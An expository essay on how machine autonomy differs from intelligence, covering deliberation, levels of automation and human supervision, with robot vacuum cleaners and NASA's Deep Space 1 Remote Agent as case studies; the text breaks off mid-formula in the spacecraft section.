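# Autonomy and intelligence in machines: why one does not imply the other, and how people are kept in the decisions

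## What autonomy, intelligence and deliberation mean in a machine

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a machine's autonomy is the degree to which it does its job without a person running it, and its intelligence is its ability to act well in conditions that nobody can fully predict. One does not seem to require the other, though people often speak as if they came together. A driverless airport train carries passengers between terminals all day, but it needs little intelligence because engineers closed off the track so that very little can get in its way. A strong chess program can beat the best human players and still have little autonomy, since it does nothing until somebody gives it a position.

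The train has plenty of autonomy but very little intelligence, and the chess program is the opposite. The most debated machines combine the two in less obvious proportions. They work alone some of the time, or make some of the decisions, and a person handles the rest. Describing these arrangements requires a few terms that are more exact than everyday ones.

### Two definitions

Autonomy can be defined without reference to intelligence. The introduction to *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016), a textbook on how machines choose and carry out actions, defines a system as autonomous when it performs its intended functions without a person directly operating it. The opposite is teleoperation, as in surgical robotics, where the machine extends a person's hands and senses while the person interprets the situation and decides what to do, perhaps with some advice from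 software. Many machines run without an operator but under supervision, so autonomy is better treated as a matter of degree. A machine is autonomous to the extent that it does its work without a person operating or constantly supervising it.

The definition above doesn't require a machine to choose its own purposes. The train runs alone, but it doesn't choose where the terminals are. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that "autonomy" in everyday use covers both self-sufficiency, which is how far a thing can manage without outside help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. The definition above is mostly about self-sufficiency.

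James Albus, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined intelligence in a way that usefully covers both machines and animals. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) defines it as "the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". Albus considers an action appropriate if it raises the probability of success, and he defines success as achieving the subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal.

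Albus puts both the ultimate goal and the criteria of success outside the system. Natural selection supplies them for animals, and designers, programmers and operators supply them for machines. A chess program can therefore count as highly intelligent even though it did not choose checkmate as its goal. A machine can also act appropriately by its criteria and badly by anybody else's. If the designers of a train controller scored it on punctuality alone, it would act appropriately, in Albus's sense, by pulling out while passengers were still boarding. Making the controller more intelligent would not fix this, because the fault would be in the criteria.

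Albus also made the definition very broad on purpose, to cover everything from an insect to an Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. His examples include a robot that spot-welds car bodies. At a minimum, he writes, intelligence requires the ability to sense the environment, make decisions and control action. Higher levels may add recognising objects and events, keeping a model of the world, and reasoning about the future. The level depends on computing power, the quality of the algorithms, and the information and values in the system's memory.

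Albus's definition of intelligence is broad enough to include thermostats, which limits how much it can distinguish. By that definition even the airport train has some intelligence, since it senses its position and brakes accordingly. So to say that autonomy and intelligence are separate can only mean that a machine can have a great deal of one and hardly any of the other. The broad definition does avoid disputes about where "real" intelligence starts. It is more useful to ask how much uncertainty a machine can face and still act appropriately. The chess program looks less impressive by that measure. Its intelligence is deep but extremely narrow, because it sees the whole board, the rules never change, and the only thing it cannot know is what its opponent will do.

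Researchers disagree about whether intelligence requires learning. Albus holds that a system can be intelligent without learning, though it must learn to become more intelligent, and he notes that many creatures behave intelligently by instinct. In the preface to *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025), the successor to their 2016 textbook, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso list acting, planning and learning as the three essential functions of an agent that acts intelligently. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a designer can load a machine with knowledge that another machine would have to learn. Still, neither definition settles where a machine's good decisions come from.

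### Deliberation

Deliberation is reasoning with predictive models, before and during action, about what to do and how to do it. Ghallab and colleagues reduce it to two questions: what will happen if the machine performs an action, and which actions should it perform, and how, to get a desired result?

They illustrate the idea with birds. A bird continuously adjusts its eyes, head and body to keep a moving target in view. These movements serve a purpose, but the bird need not predict anything, because each movement follows from what the eye registers at that instant. A bird that wants food beyond its reach might instead find a piece of wire, wedge it, bend it into a hook and pull the food out. This bird has to relate several actions to one another, and some of them, such as bending the wire, help only by making a later step possible. Researchers have observed this sort of behaviour in crows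 and rooks. Nau's (2025) lecture slides for *Acting, Planning, and Learning* describe a New Caledonian crow that first tries the wire as it is, fails, and only then bends it.

The target-tracking bird is an example of reactive control, in which fixed rules set each action directly from current sensor readings, without predicting results. A thermostat is a simpler example. Reactive control is often the better engineering choice because it is fast and needs no model of the world, which could be wrong.

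Planning is the part of deliberation that chooses and orders actions to reach a goal. It combines prediction with search. The machine holds a model, which Nau writes as s′ = γ(s, a), meaning that action a in state s leads to state s′. Starting from the present state s₀, a planner applies the model to one possible action to get s₁, applies it again to get s₂, and so on, without carrying out any of the actions. It is looking for a sequence a₁, …, aₙ whose last state satisfies the goal. This is difficult because there are so many possible sequences. With ten possible actions at every step, there are a million sequences of six steps and ten billion sequences of ten.

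Planners cope partly by using simplified models. Somebody planning to take a book from a shelf considers where the book is and whether a hand is free, but ignores how much room there is for the fingers. Ghallab and colleagues call this a descriptive model, meaning one that covers what an action achieves. To get the book down, the person also needs an operational model, which covers how to perform the action, including finger room and what to do if somebody is standing in front of the shelf. The same distinction applies to their example of a robot fetching an object from another room. "Open the door" is a single step in the plan, but to carry it out the robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull, while checking that the door is opening.

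This is why the paper argues that planning is only part of deliberation, and sometimes a small part. In one of its examples, a hotel guest leaves breakfast for his room, sees that the lift is on another floor and takes the stairs. After a few steps he notices that he has left his key on the table, and goes back for it. He didn't need a plan to reach his room, but he did compare how things were going with what he expected, and changed course when they differed.

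On the same principle, a machine can alternate between planning and acting. It plans some way towards the goal, carries out the first step or first few steps, observes the result, and plans again from there. Robotics engineers call this a receding horizon. It suits changeable surroundings because the early steps of a plan are usually more reliable than the later ones. In an earlier position paper, *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) give the example of a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra, who books the long flight in advance but leaves open where to have lunch at Milan airport. They argue that plans should stay partial as long as preventing possible mistakes would take more effort in modelling, information-gathering and planning than the harm from those mistakes would justify. When a mistake would be serious or irreversible,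 there is more reason to work out the whole plan first.

### The functioning envelope

Deliberation is costly to build and run, so engineers avoid it when they can. Ghallab and colleagues list machines that work autonomously without much of it: robots that paint and weld in factories, vending machines, and driverless trains. They write that the designer does the deliberation for these machines. The designer works out beforehand which variations can occur, gives the machine a response to each, and arranges the surroundings to prevent any others. A machine's functioning envelope is the range of conditions and tasks for which the designer has prepared it.

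For the airport train, the envelope might include a full carriage, a wet rail and a bag caught in a door. The controller can deal with the bag without understanding what a bag is, because a sensor in the door triggers a rule that reopens it. Much of the work went into the closed track and the platform doors, and Ghallab and colleagues say of such cases that automation engineers have "deliberately (and wisely)" removed the problems from the environment. The warehouse robots of Kiva Systems, now part of Amazon Robotics, show how far this approach can go. As Nau describes the system, software finds the robot nearest to the shelving unit that holds an ordered item and sends it there. The robot follows bar-code stickers on the floor, slides under the unit, lifts it and carries it to a person, who picks out the item. Finding its way around a building is generally hard for a robot, but the stickers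 remove most of the difficulty. Picking one object out of a jumble is also hard, and the designers left that task to a person.

A machine has no ready response to situations outside the envelope of conditions it was designed for. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, an early essay on how people and computers might work together, noted the same limit in ordinary programs. A program can branch on intermediate results, but the programmer must foresee every alternative, and an unforeseen one halts the process until somebody extends the program. For machines that act on the physical world, Ghallab and colleagues describe a similar failure mode, in which a person takes over the deliberate action. For example, if a suitcase lies on the track, the train stops and somebody comes to look.

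That person is the machine's fallback, meaning whoever or whatever must bring the situation to safety when the machine cannot continue. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which automation leaves operators with very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. An operator who steps in twice a year gets hardly any practice, and the events that require stepping in are those the designer failed to foresee or could not handle.

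The alternative is for the machine to deliberate. Ghallab and colleagues argue that the higher the need for autonomy and for diversity in tasks and environments, the higher the need for deliberation. A surgical robot under a surgeon's hands meets a different body every time, so its work is diverse, but the surgeon deliberates and the robot need not. The train has autonomy without diversity, so its designer could do the deliberating in advance. A rescue robot in a collapsed building or a satellite beyond easy reach of its operators needs autonomy and faces diverse situations, so it has to deliberate for itself. The preface to *Automated Planning and Acting* gives a more practical version of the rule, that a system that must work autonomously needs deliberation once its tasks or environments are too diverse to engineer into innate behaviours. The book describes the same pattern in nature, where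 sponges and worms in stable niches get by without much deliberation, and species that faced rapid change had to develop more.

The car terminal at Bremen shows that a job with a simple outline can vary greatly in its details. The terminal has over 120,000 storage places and a dozen stations where workers treat or repair cars. The outline is always the same: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver. A person can write that plan down once, so no machine needs to search for it. But a car may arrive damaged, a storage area may be full, and unloading procedures differ between brands. Carrying out the fixed plan can therefore still take a great deal of deliberation, because a system that manages the port must work out what "store" involves for each car under that day's conditions.

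The rule is qualitative, with no unit of diversity, and what counts as diverse depends on how much the designer can foresee. It also describes what a machine needs, but meeting that need does not guarantee that the machine will work. Ghallab and colleagues observe that a machine's predictive models are often limited, and a machine that deliberates with a poor model may do worse than one that stops and calls a person.

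The rule seems less secure for machines that learn. The paper accepts that training can turn elaborate deliberation into fast low-level responses, so the border between deliberating and reacting moves with experience. A trained response may also cover situations that no designer listed. It is hard to tell from such a machine's behaviour alone whether it is predicting or only reacting, and hard for anyone, including its builders, to define the limits of its envelope.

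### Partial autonomy

Most machines that do difficult work have an arrangement in between. Under partial autonomy the machine makes some decisions alone, and people make or confirm the others. Writers on autonomous weapons have given the main options short names. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's decision before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a watching person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no person has a part in the decision. ("Human in the loop" has other uses too. In machine learning it often means that people help to train a model, and in simulation that a real person sits at the controls.)

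An older and finer division comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They thought that fully autonomous robots for such work were beyond the engineering of the day, but they wanted some of the benefits anyway. Among other things, they suggested supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and monitors it, and a scale of ten levels of automation. Their original table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version, which Johnson and colleagues reprint. A paraphrase follows.

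| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a set delay | A veto during the delay |
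| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Hearing about it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Suppose an underwater vehicle has to lift a dropped instrument off the seabed, and the decision is where to grip it. At level 5 the computer picks the handle, marks it on the operator's screen and holds the arm still until the operator agrees, so the instrument stays on the seabed if the operator has left the room. At level 6 the computer picks the same handle but closes the arm after, say, twenty seconds unless the operator stops it, so it goes ahead even when nobody is watching. At level 10 the arm closes as soon as the computer has chosen, and the operator cannot prevent it and may not be told.

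The human is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at level 10. Levels 7 to 9 also leave the human out of the current decision and differ only in what the human learns afterward. That information may help with the next decision but cannot undo a bad grip.

Levels 5 and 6 differ only in what happens if the operator stays silent. The vehicle, the arm, the software and the choice of handle could all be identical. Capability is what a system can do when somebody allows it to try, and permission is what it may do without asking. The scale grades permission, at least from level 5 upwards. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about a version of level 6 to which they added a reporting step. A rating of six out of ten doesn't show that the machine is fully autonomous by the test of self-sufficiency, because it can do every part of the task itself, but has no autonomy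 by the test of self-directedness, because it does everything at a person's direction.

Johnson and colleagues make several other good criticisms of the scale, including one about its scope. The title of Sheridan and Verplank's table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as the choice of a grip, but later writers applied it to whole systems and missions. Sheridan himself later remarked with some surprise that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Applying the scale so widely causes trouble because a rating depends on how broadly the task is defined. The cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had to find their way round a course on their own. A successful entrant could be called fully autonomous at that task, even though it could not go and buy groceries. Some failed entrants could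 follow a road but could not deal with traffic, and they too would be fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation.

They also doubt that a higher level always gives the machine more power. At level 3, the computer shortens a list of options and the person chooses from what is left. If the person has no other way to find out what the options were, the computer has largely made the decision. For example, an operator who sees only three possible grips, all of them bad, has little control.

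These objections apply mainly to grading an entire machine on the scale, as people often do. Similar scales now exist for road vehicles and AI agents. The original scale was meant for one decision at a time, and for that its levels are still a quick and fairly precise way to state who must act and what happens if nobody does.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of the problem by rating the level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. The underwater vehicle might scan the seabed with sonar by itself, flag shapes that could be the instrument but leave the operator to identify them, wait for approval of the grip, and then carry out the whole grasp without help. Its automation would be high for gathering information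 and for action, but much lower for analysis and decision. With another vehicle, software might identify and choose the target, and an operator might then steer every movement of the arm towards it. A single number would not show how different the jobs of the people working with these two vehicles are.

The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The effects to weigh include the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The last two are a form of Bainbridge's worry, because a person who only approves good suggestions will in time become worse at spotting a bad one.

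Johnson and colleagues criticize even this version for treating the four functions as separable when each depends on the others. If the sonar software misses the instrument, the operator can't exercise authority over the grip because there will be no grip to approve. They propose listing what the person and the computer need from each other at every step. Before approving an action, for instance, a person needs the reasoning behind it and some measure of the computer's confidence. A person who has a veto but lacks this information has only a limited role in the decision.

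### Four questions to ask of a machine

None of these schemes gives a complete description, but together they suggest four questions that apply equally to a vacuum cleaner, a spacecraft or a program that writes software.

1. **Who supervises the machine, and when?** A person may watch all the time, look in at intervals, or wait for an alarm. Staff in a control room may keep an eye on many airport trains at once and attend to one only when it stops. A chess player who uses a program for analysis inspects every move it proposes.

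2. **What variation does the machine cope with?** This is the question of the envelope: which surroundings, tasks and mishaps it can handle, and how much of that comes from the machine itself rather than from engineers who tidied up its surroundings. The train copes with a wet rail. The chess program copes with any legal position, and with nothing that is not a chess position.

3. **Who deliberates: the designer, the machine or a person?** Usually all of them do some of it, at different times. The train's designer did nearly all of it years ago, and a person does the rest when something blocks the track. The chess program searches through possible moves afresh at every turn.

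4. **Which decisions stay with people?** The goal and the criteria of success do in every case, if Albus is right. Beyond those, the answer may be a choice among options, an approval, a veto with a time limit, or the handling of whatever the machine cannot. For the train it includes when to restart after an emergency stop. For the chess program it includes whether to play the move.

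## A robot vacuum cleaner works alone without planning

An early robot vacuum cleaner has no map of the room, no route, and no record of where it has cleaned. It drives until it hits something, turns, and drives on. But owners leave it running in an empty house, so it has a good deal of autonomy. In *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, a patent that the manufacturer iRobot obtained in 2004, Jones and Mass describe such a machine in enough detail to follow a whole run.

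### Sensors, behaviours and priorities

The preferred version is a round sweeper on two driven wheels. Two sensors at the front detect contact, and the delay between their signals gives a rough angle for the collision. Four infrared sensors point at the floor to detect drops such as staircases. Another detects a wall close to the robot's right side, and a further sensor detects when a wheel loses contact with the floor. The processor has 256 bytes of working memory, enough for about three lines of printed text.

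Suppose the owner puts the robot in a living room and presses the "medium" button, which stands for 20.8 square metres. The robot starts in an outward spiral, each loop overlapping the one before. At the first bump it switches to following the wall. When the side sensor stops detecting the wall, the robot steers slightly right until the sensor detects it again, then slightly left. After a random distance of about one to five metres, the robot starts bouncing around the room. It drives straight at about 0.3 metres a second, and at each bump the program picks a random new heading that points away from the obstacle. After about ten bumps the robot follows a wall again, and it alternates between wall-following and bouncing until it reaches the time and distance limits for a medium room.

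Jones and Mass call these routines behaviours. All of them run at once, and an arbitration program gives control of the wheels to the active behaviour with the highest priority. Driving straight is the default and has the lowest priority. The cleaning behaviours rank above it, escape behaviours for a stuck robot rank higher still, and avoiding a drop overrides everything. If the robot follows a wall that ends at the top of a staircase, the cliff sensors trigger a rule that turns the robot on the spot until they detect floor again. The robot then resumes following the wall. The program does not need to predict the fall, because the designers anticipated it when they wrote the rule.

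This is almost purely reactive control. The exceptions are some timers and counters, including a running average of the distance between bumps. After each bump, the program adds three quarters of the old average to one quarter of the latest distance. A high average suggests open floor, so the program starts another spiral. The program keeps some record of the past but makes no predictions.

The robot's movement can look more purposeful than it is, as its designers intended. Its spirals are partly meant to give owners this impression. Jones and Mass count "perceived effectiveness" as a measure of success, along with coverage and cleaning rate, because users think better of a machine that seems to move deliberately.

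### Control in layers

In the mid-1980s, as Gat recalled in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most AI researchers thought that a mobile robot's control system should consist of a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the problem by behaviour instead. He pointed out that under the usual scheme every stage has to exist before the robot can run, and a change to one stage can force changes in its neighbours. Brooks started with a complete control system that only avoided contact with objects. Once he had debugged it he never altered it, and he added a second layer on top to make the robot wander.

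The lowest layer treats every object the robot's sonar detects as a source of repulsion, which weakens with the square of the distance. It adds the repulsions together, and if the total is large enough, the robot turns and moves away. The robot also halts if an object is directly ahead. With this layer alone, the robot finds an empty space and stays there until something approaches. Two people can herd it through a doorway. The wandering layer produces a new heading about every ten seconds, adjusts it for the repulsions, and sends it to the motors in place of the lower layer's command.

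Brooks calls this replacement "suppression". A message from the upper layer blocks the lower layer's commands for a set period. If the messages stop, the lower layer's commands get through again, so the robot can still avoid obstacles when the upper layer fails.

Brooks's scheme as a whole does include planning. Even the wandering layer looks ahead slightly to avoid collisions. The next layer, which Brooks had partly built, includes a path-planning module, and the one after that, still unbuilt, was to map the surroundings and plan routes. Only the lowest layers closely match the early vacuum cleaner. Jones and Mass refer readers to a textbook that Jones co-wrote with Anita Flynn, who had commented on drafts of Brooks's paper, so the two designs are at least closely related. But the vacuum cleaner has a central arbiter, whereas Brooks wanted no central control module.

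Brooks also thought map-making was crucial if cheap robots were to do useful work among people. The early vacuum cleaners worked without maps because mistakes matter unusually little in floor cleaning. The robot does not have to reach any particular place, and going over the same patch twice only wastes time.

### How much floor random movement covers

We can estimate that lost time for a floor of area A = 20 m², a cleaning swath w = 0.25 m wide and a speed v = 0.3 m/s. The robot sweeps wv = 0.075 m² every second, so covering the floor once without overlap takes T = A/(wv), or about 267 seconds.

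Now let the robot move at random, and let C be the fraction of the floor that it has covered by time t. It still sweeps 0.075 m² a second, but on average only a fraction 1 − C of that is new floor. Hence

dC/dt = (1 − C)/T, which gives C(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T).

A perfect route would cover the whole floor in about four and a half minutes (267 seconds). In that time, the random robot covers 63% of it. The robot takes about thirteen minutes (800 seconds) to reach 95%, and another four to reach 98%. This is wasteful, but the extra time matters little to somebody who is out.

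The formula assumes that the robot is equally likely to be anywhere on the floor at any moment, regardless of where it has just been. It also assumes an open floor, constant speed, no time spent turning, and a brush that cleans in one pass. Most of these assumptions overstate how well the robot performs. Jones and Mass write that, for high confidence of 98% coverage in a room without obstacles, a random robot must run about five times as long as one on a perfect route, compared with 3.9 times under the formula. Part of the difference may arise because the formula gives average coverage, while high confidence requires extra time to allow for unlucky runs.

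Furniture can make a bigger difference. Jones and Mass compare the robot to a gas released into one of several connected chambers. The gas eventually spreads evenly, but a robot's battery may run out first. In their example of two rooms joined by a narrow passage, a robot that only bounced did not find the passage during its run. They therefore made the robot alternate between bouncing and following walls, since a wall can lead it through the gap. Here too, the designers foresaw a difficulty and supplied a rule, so the robot does not need to represent the passage.

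Vaussard, Fink and colleagues (2013), in *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem*, tested seven commercial models in a mock two-room apartment of 15.5 m² and measured coverage with an overhead camera. Three models moved at random with a few fixed behaviours, and four built maps. The random models took a long time but covered the floor reliably. Even the slowest mapping model was three times faster on average.

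That ratio happens to match the formula's figure for 95% coverage, but the match means little because the random robots had no good way to measure their own coverage and usually kept running long after they had stopped reaching new floor. The researchers also counted floor as covered when the robot's body passed over it, although the brush is narrower.

### A vacuum cleaner that plans its route

The four mapping robots used simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, in which a robot builds a map while working out its position on it. Three did this with a camera aimed at the ceiling and one with a laser scanner. With a map, a program can divide the floor into strips, choose which to drive next, and send the robot back to its base when none remain. This is a modest form of deliberation, because the program has to predict where driving a strip will take the robot.

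The extra reasoning uses little power. Vaussard and colleagues estimate that SLAM took 1.9 watts in the laser-guided robot, about 6% of its power while cleaning, compared with nearly 24 watts for the brush and suction. The mapping robots also used less energy per square metre because they finished sooner.

It did not always produce better coverage. Two of the camera-guided robots failed to reach a spot between a sofa, a wall and a bin in half of their runs, while a third, which drove narrower strips, reached it in all eleven of its runs. *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, from the review site RTINGS, also reports that a Roomba with a comparatively simple mapping system scored very well because it covered rooms thoroughly and moved slowly around furniture. Robots that move randomly have also stayed on the market. The same site's *iRobot Roomba 694 Robot Vacuum Review*, updated in January 2024, describes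 an entry-level model that cannot map rooms at all.

The mapping vacuum cleaner plans more than the older kind, but people don't supervise it any less. With either machine, the owner starts it, leaves, and comes back when it has finished or got stuck.

### Cables, steep edges and slippery floors

Both kinds sometimes get stuck because homes contain things they can't handle. Loose cables are a common example. If something jams the brush of the robot that Jones and Mass describe, the program switches off the brush motor, makes the robot turn sharply after one, four and seven seconds, and restarts the brush at thirteen. A counter rises with each jam and falls slowly in between. If it reaches a limit, the robot shuts itself off. The robot normally turns round at a steep edge, but it may also shut off if its cliff sensors detect a drop for too long.

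Wheel slip on a slippery floor has little effect on a robot that moves randomly, since its program hardly depends on where it is, though its spirals will drift. Slip is much more serious for a robot that tracks its position by counting wheel turns, a method known as dead reckoning, because the count goes up even when the robot has not moved. Jones and Mass cite an earlier robot called Cye, which depended on dead reckoning and could get lost without detecting it.

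A camera or laser can correct such errors, but a camera needs light. iRobot tells owners of camera-guided models to keep the house bright enough and doors open and clear. Older models that don't plan work just as well in the dark, so planning has not simply widened the range of conditions in which a vacuum can work.

When the robot stops, the owner works out what went wrong, cuts the cord out of the brush, and decides whether to pick up the other cables before starting it again. Owners do much of this planning in advance. Vaussard and colleagues cite several studies in which most households had to change the layout of their homes for the robot to work well, much as the airport train's track is closed off.

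Owners can also reduce a robot's autonomy without changing its software. Vaussard and colleagues gave Roombas to nine households for six months, and most households switched the robot off and unplugged its charging station between uses to save electricity. This left the robot's capability unchanged, but it could not start on a schedule, so someone had to turn it on each time.

The four questions about supervision, variation, deliberation and decisions therefore have nearly the same answers for both kinds of vacuum cleaner.

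| Question | Bump-and-turn vacuum cleaner | Mapping vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it, and when? | Nobody during a normal run; the owner comes if it stops | The same |
| What variation does it cope with? | Unfamiliar rooms and furniture, in light or darkness | Unfamiliar rooms and furniture, but a camera needs light |
| Who deliberates? | The designers beforehand, and the owner when it gets stuck | The same people, and the machine when it plans its route |
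| Which decisions stay with people? | When to clean, how to prepare the floor, what to do after a stop | The same |

### Automatic or autonomous?

Some might object that a robot vacuum cleaner is automatic, like a washing machine, rather than autonomous, because it only follows rules fixed at the factory. The strength of this objection depends on what more autonomy is supposed to require.

One candidate is success under uncertainty. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, calls a system autonomous if it can achieve a set of goals under a set of uncertainties, in itself and in its environment, without outside intervention. Without uncertainty, engineers could program every step ahead of time. The level of autonomy L is a product:

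L = (measure of the set of goals) × (measure of the set of uncertainties).

By this test the vacuum cleaner is autonomous. Its goal is to cover the floor, and its designers did not know the shape of the room or the position of the furniture. Antsaklis (2019), in *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels*, attributes a low degree of autonomy even to a fixed feedback controller, a simpler device that corrects errors by one unchanging rule. On this view, automatic devices are at the low end of the scale of autonomy rather than outside it.

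Antsaklis's definition causes a problem elsewhere, because it makes some competence part of autonomy. Albus defines intelligence as acting well under uncertainty, so anything autonomous in Antsaklis's sense must have at least a little intelligence. If one also judged intelligence purely by results, autonomy and intelligence would be nearly the same. Intelligence would still not imply autonomy, as with the chess program, but the claim that autonomy does not imply intelligence would be in doubt.

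Antsaklis deliberately leaves the means of achieving a goal out of the definition of autonomy, and uses them instead to judge whether a system is smart or intelligent. A robot vacuum that moves at random can therefore be as autonomous as one that plans its route, if both achieve the same goal under the same uncertainties, even though the second is much more intelligent. Antsaklis adds that "Higher autonomy typically involves higher intelligence", where "typically" allows for exceptions.

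The airport train scores lower under this definition because the closed track removes most of the uncertainty, which makes L small even though nobody drives the train. If autonomy instead means how little supervision a machine needs, engineers can increase it by improving the controller or by fencing the track. This second definition seems better for judging how much human attention a machine needs, while Antsaklis's is better for judging how much the machine itself can handle. He concedes, however, that systems with different goals are hard to compare.

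A stricter definition of autonomy requires a system to set its own goals. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler describes a fully autonomous agent as one that arrives at its own life-plan and revises it in the light of experience. He also recognises a milder autonomy, in which people cede significant control to a machine within its domain, and he places driverless cars and autonomous weapons in this category. If only full autonomy counted, neither these machines nor the vacuum cleaner would be autonomous.

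Wheeler also reports an analysis by Margaret Boden that gives the strongest version of the objection. Boden grades autonomy by how far a system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the system rather than from an outside designer, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. The bump-and-turn vacuum cleaner would score close to zero on all three, because its designers wrote its rules and nothing it encounters while cleaning will change them.

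If autonomy means full autonomy, a high degree of it would imply a high degree of intelligence, because forming a life-plan and revising it on evidence takes a great deal of intelligence. The claim that intelligence does not imply autonomy would be even stronger, because no chess program chooses its own goal.

Wheeler holds that even the milder sense of autonomy requires a machine to sort the world reliably into the categories that matter ethically to people, such as combatants and non-combatants. The robot that Jones and Mass describe cannot tell a wall from any other solid obstacle, but it can work alone because the difference seldom matters for sweeping a floor. Wheeler's condition seems right for weapons and cars but too strong as a general rule.

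The objection has some basis, since the designers did nearly all the reasoning. But deliberating and choosing goals already have their own terms. If "autonomy" also required either one, there would be no convenient word for whether a machine needs supervision.

### From "none" to "not much"

By Albus's broad definition, the vacuum cleaner has some intelligence, as do the thermostat and the airport train, so it cannot be an example of autonomy without intelligence. The defensible claim is that a high degree of autonomy does not imply a high degree of intelligence. One machine with a lot of autonomy and little intelligence is enough to establish this.

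Saying that a robot vacuum cleaner has high autonomy and little intelligence requires a standard for each, and the two qualities have no common scale. Comparing vacuum cleaners that map with those that do not avoids most of this problem. The mapping kind has more computing power, better algorithms and more information in memory, all of which raise the level of intelligence on Albus's account. Yet owners leave both kinds alone in much the same way, so the amount of supervision a machine needs does not determine how intelligent it is.

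Better sensors may make some mapping models slightly more autonomous, because robots that get stuck less often need rescuing less often. *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* credits laser sensors and lifting systems with helping robots move through a space without getting stuck. But the gain in autonomy is small compared with the gain in intelligence, because the older kind could already finish an ordinary room by itself.

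The claim that autonomy does not imply intelligence leaves open how often the two go together. The vacuum cleaner needs little intelligence because its mistakes do little harm and help is close by. It can bump into the same table leg repeatedly, and a patch it misses on Monday may get cleaned on Tuesday. Random turns and an automatic shut-off would be much less adequate for a machine on a mission that one bad move could end, with nobody nearby to help.

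## Deep Space 1: a spacecraft that made its own plans

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies in flight. One was the Remote Agent, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that controlled several of the spacecraft's systems during two runs in May 1999. People on the ground gave the program goals. It worked out on board how to achieve them, sent the commands, and made a new plan when a piece of equipment seemed to fail.

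Deep Space 1 needed to plan its actions, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, which can wander about until the floor is clean. The spacecraft had to point its camera and engine in the right directions at the right times, share out limited power, and stay on course for an asteroid it would pass in July.

### Timed commands and goals

A spacecraft usually follows a timed sequence of commands. As Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, a large, highly skilled team on the ground writes the commands for each activity in order, so that the sequence breaks no known operating rules. A sequence for navigation pictures might turn the spacecraft towards an asteroid at 14:00, switch on the camera at 14:30, take pictures at 14:35, turn the spacecraft again at 15:30 and start the engine at 16:00.

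Such a spacecraft already works alone, since nobody steers it from minute to minute. But people have planned its actions beforehand, and they send it only the resulting sequence of commands. The sequence does not record that the engine has to wait for the second turn. If that turn failed, the computer would still start the engine at 16:00, and the engine would push in the wrong direction. The computer cannot work out which of the later commands still make sense.

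Engineers therefore program a spacecraft to drop its sequence after a serious fault, put itself into a safe condition and wait for help. They call this safing. They do prepare some sequences to continue through many faults, and *Remote Agent Experiment*, the project's technical report by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, gives the example of the Cassini probe's entry into orbit around Saturn. The analysis this requires is expensive, so in less critical phases a fault usually means work for the ground team. Deep Space 1 went into safe mode on 6 May 1999, shortly before the experiment, and its team took about a week to recover it fully.

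With the Remote Agent, people could send goals instead of timed commands. The experiment's two goals were to carry out navigation activities for an hour every day and to run the ion engine for at most twelve hours. Neither goal specified which asteroids to photograph, when to turn, or what to do if the camera broke.

### The planner and scheduler

A small program called the mission manager holds the long-term goals, selects those for the next few days and passes them to the planner. The planner also receives a description of the spacecraft's state at the start of the plan. It then fills a set of timelines, one for each aspect of the spacecraft that matters, such as its direction, engine and camera. Each entry is an action or a condition that lasts for some period.

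The planner's model consists largely of rules about which entries in a plan require other entries. To determine its orbit, the spacecraft needs pictures of asteroids, so the planner queries the navigation software for suitable ones. The camera must point at the asteroid the whole time it is taking a picture, so the spacecraft usually has to turn first. Another program estimates how long the turn will take. Each new entry can add requirements, and the plan is complete when it satisfies all of them.

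The rules for the engine show how this works. Suppose the engine thrusts from time s to time e, and the spacecraft holds a steady direction from p to q. The model requires

p ≤ s and e ≤ q,

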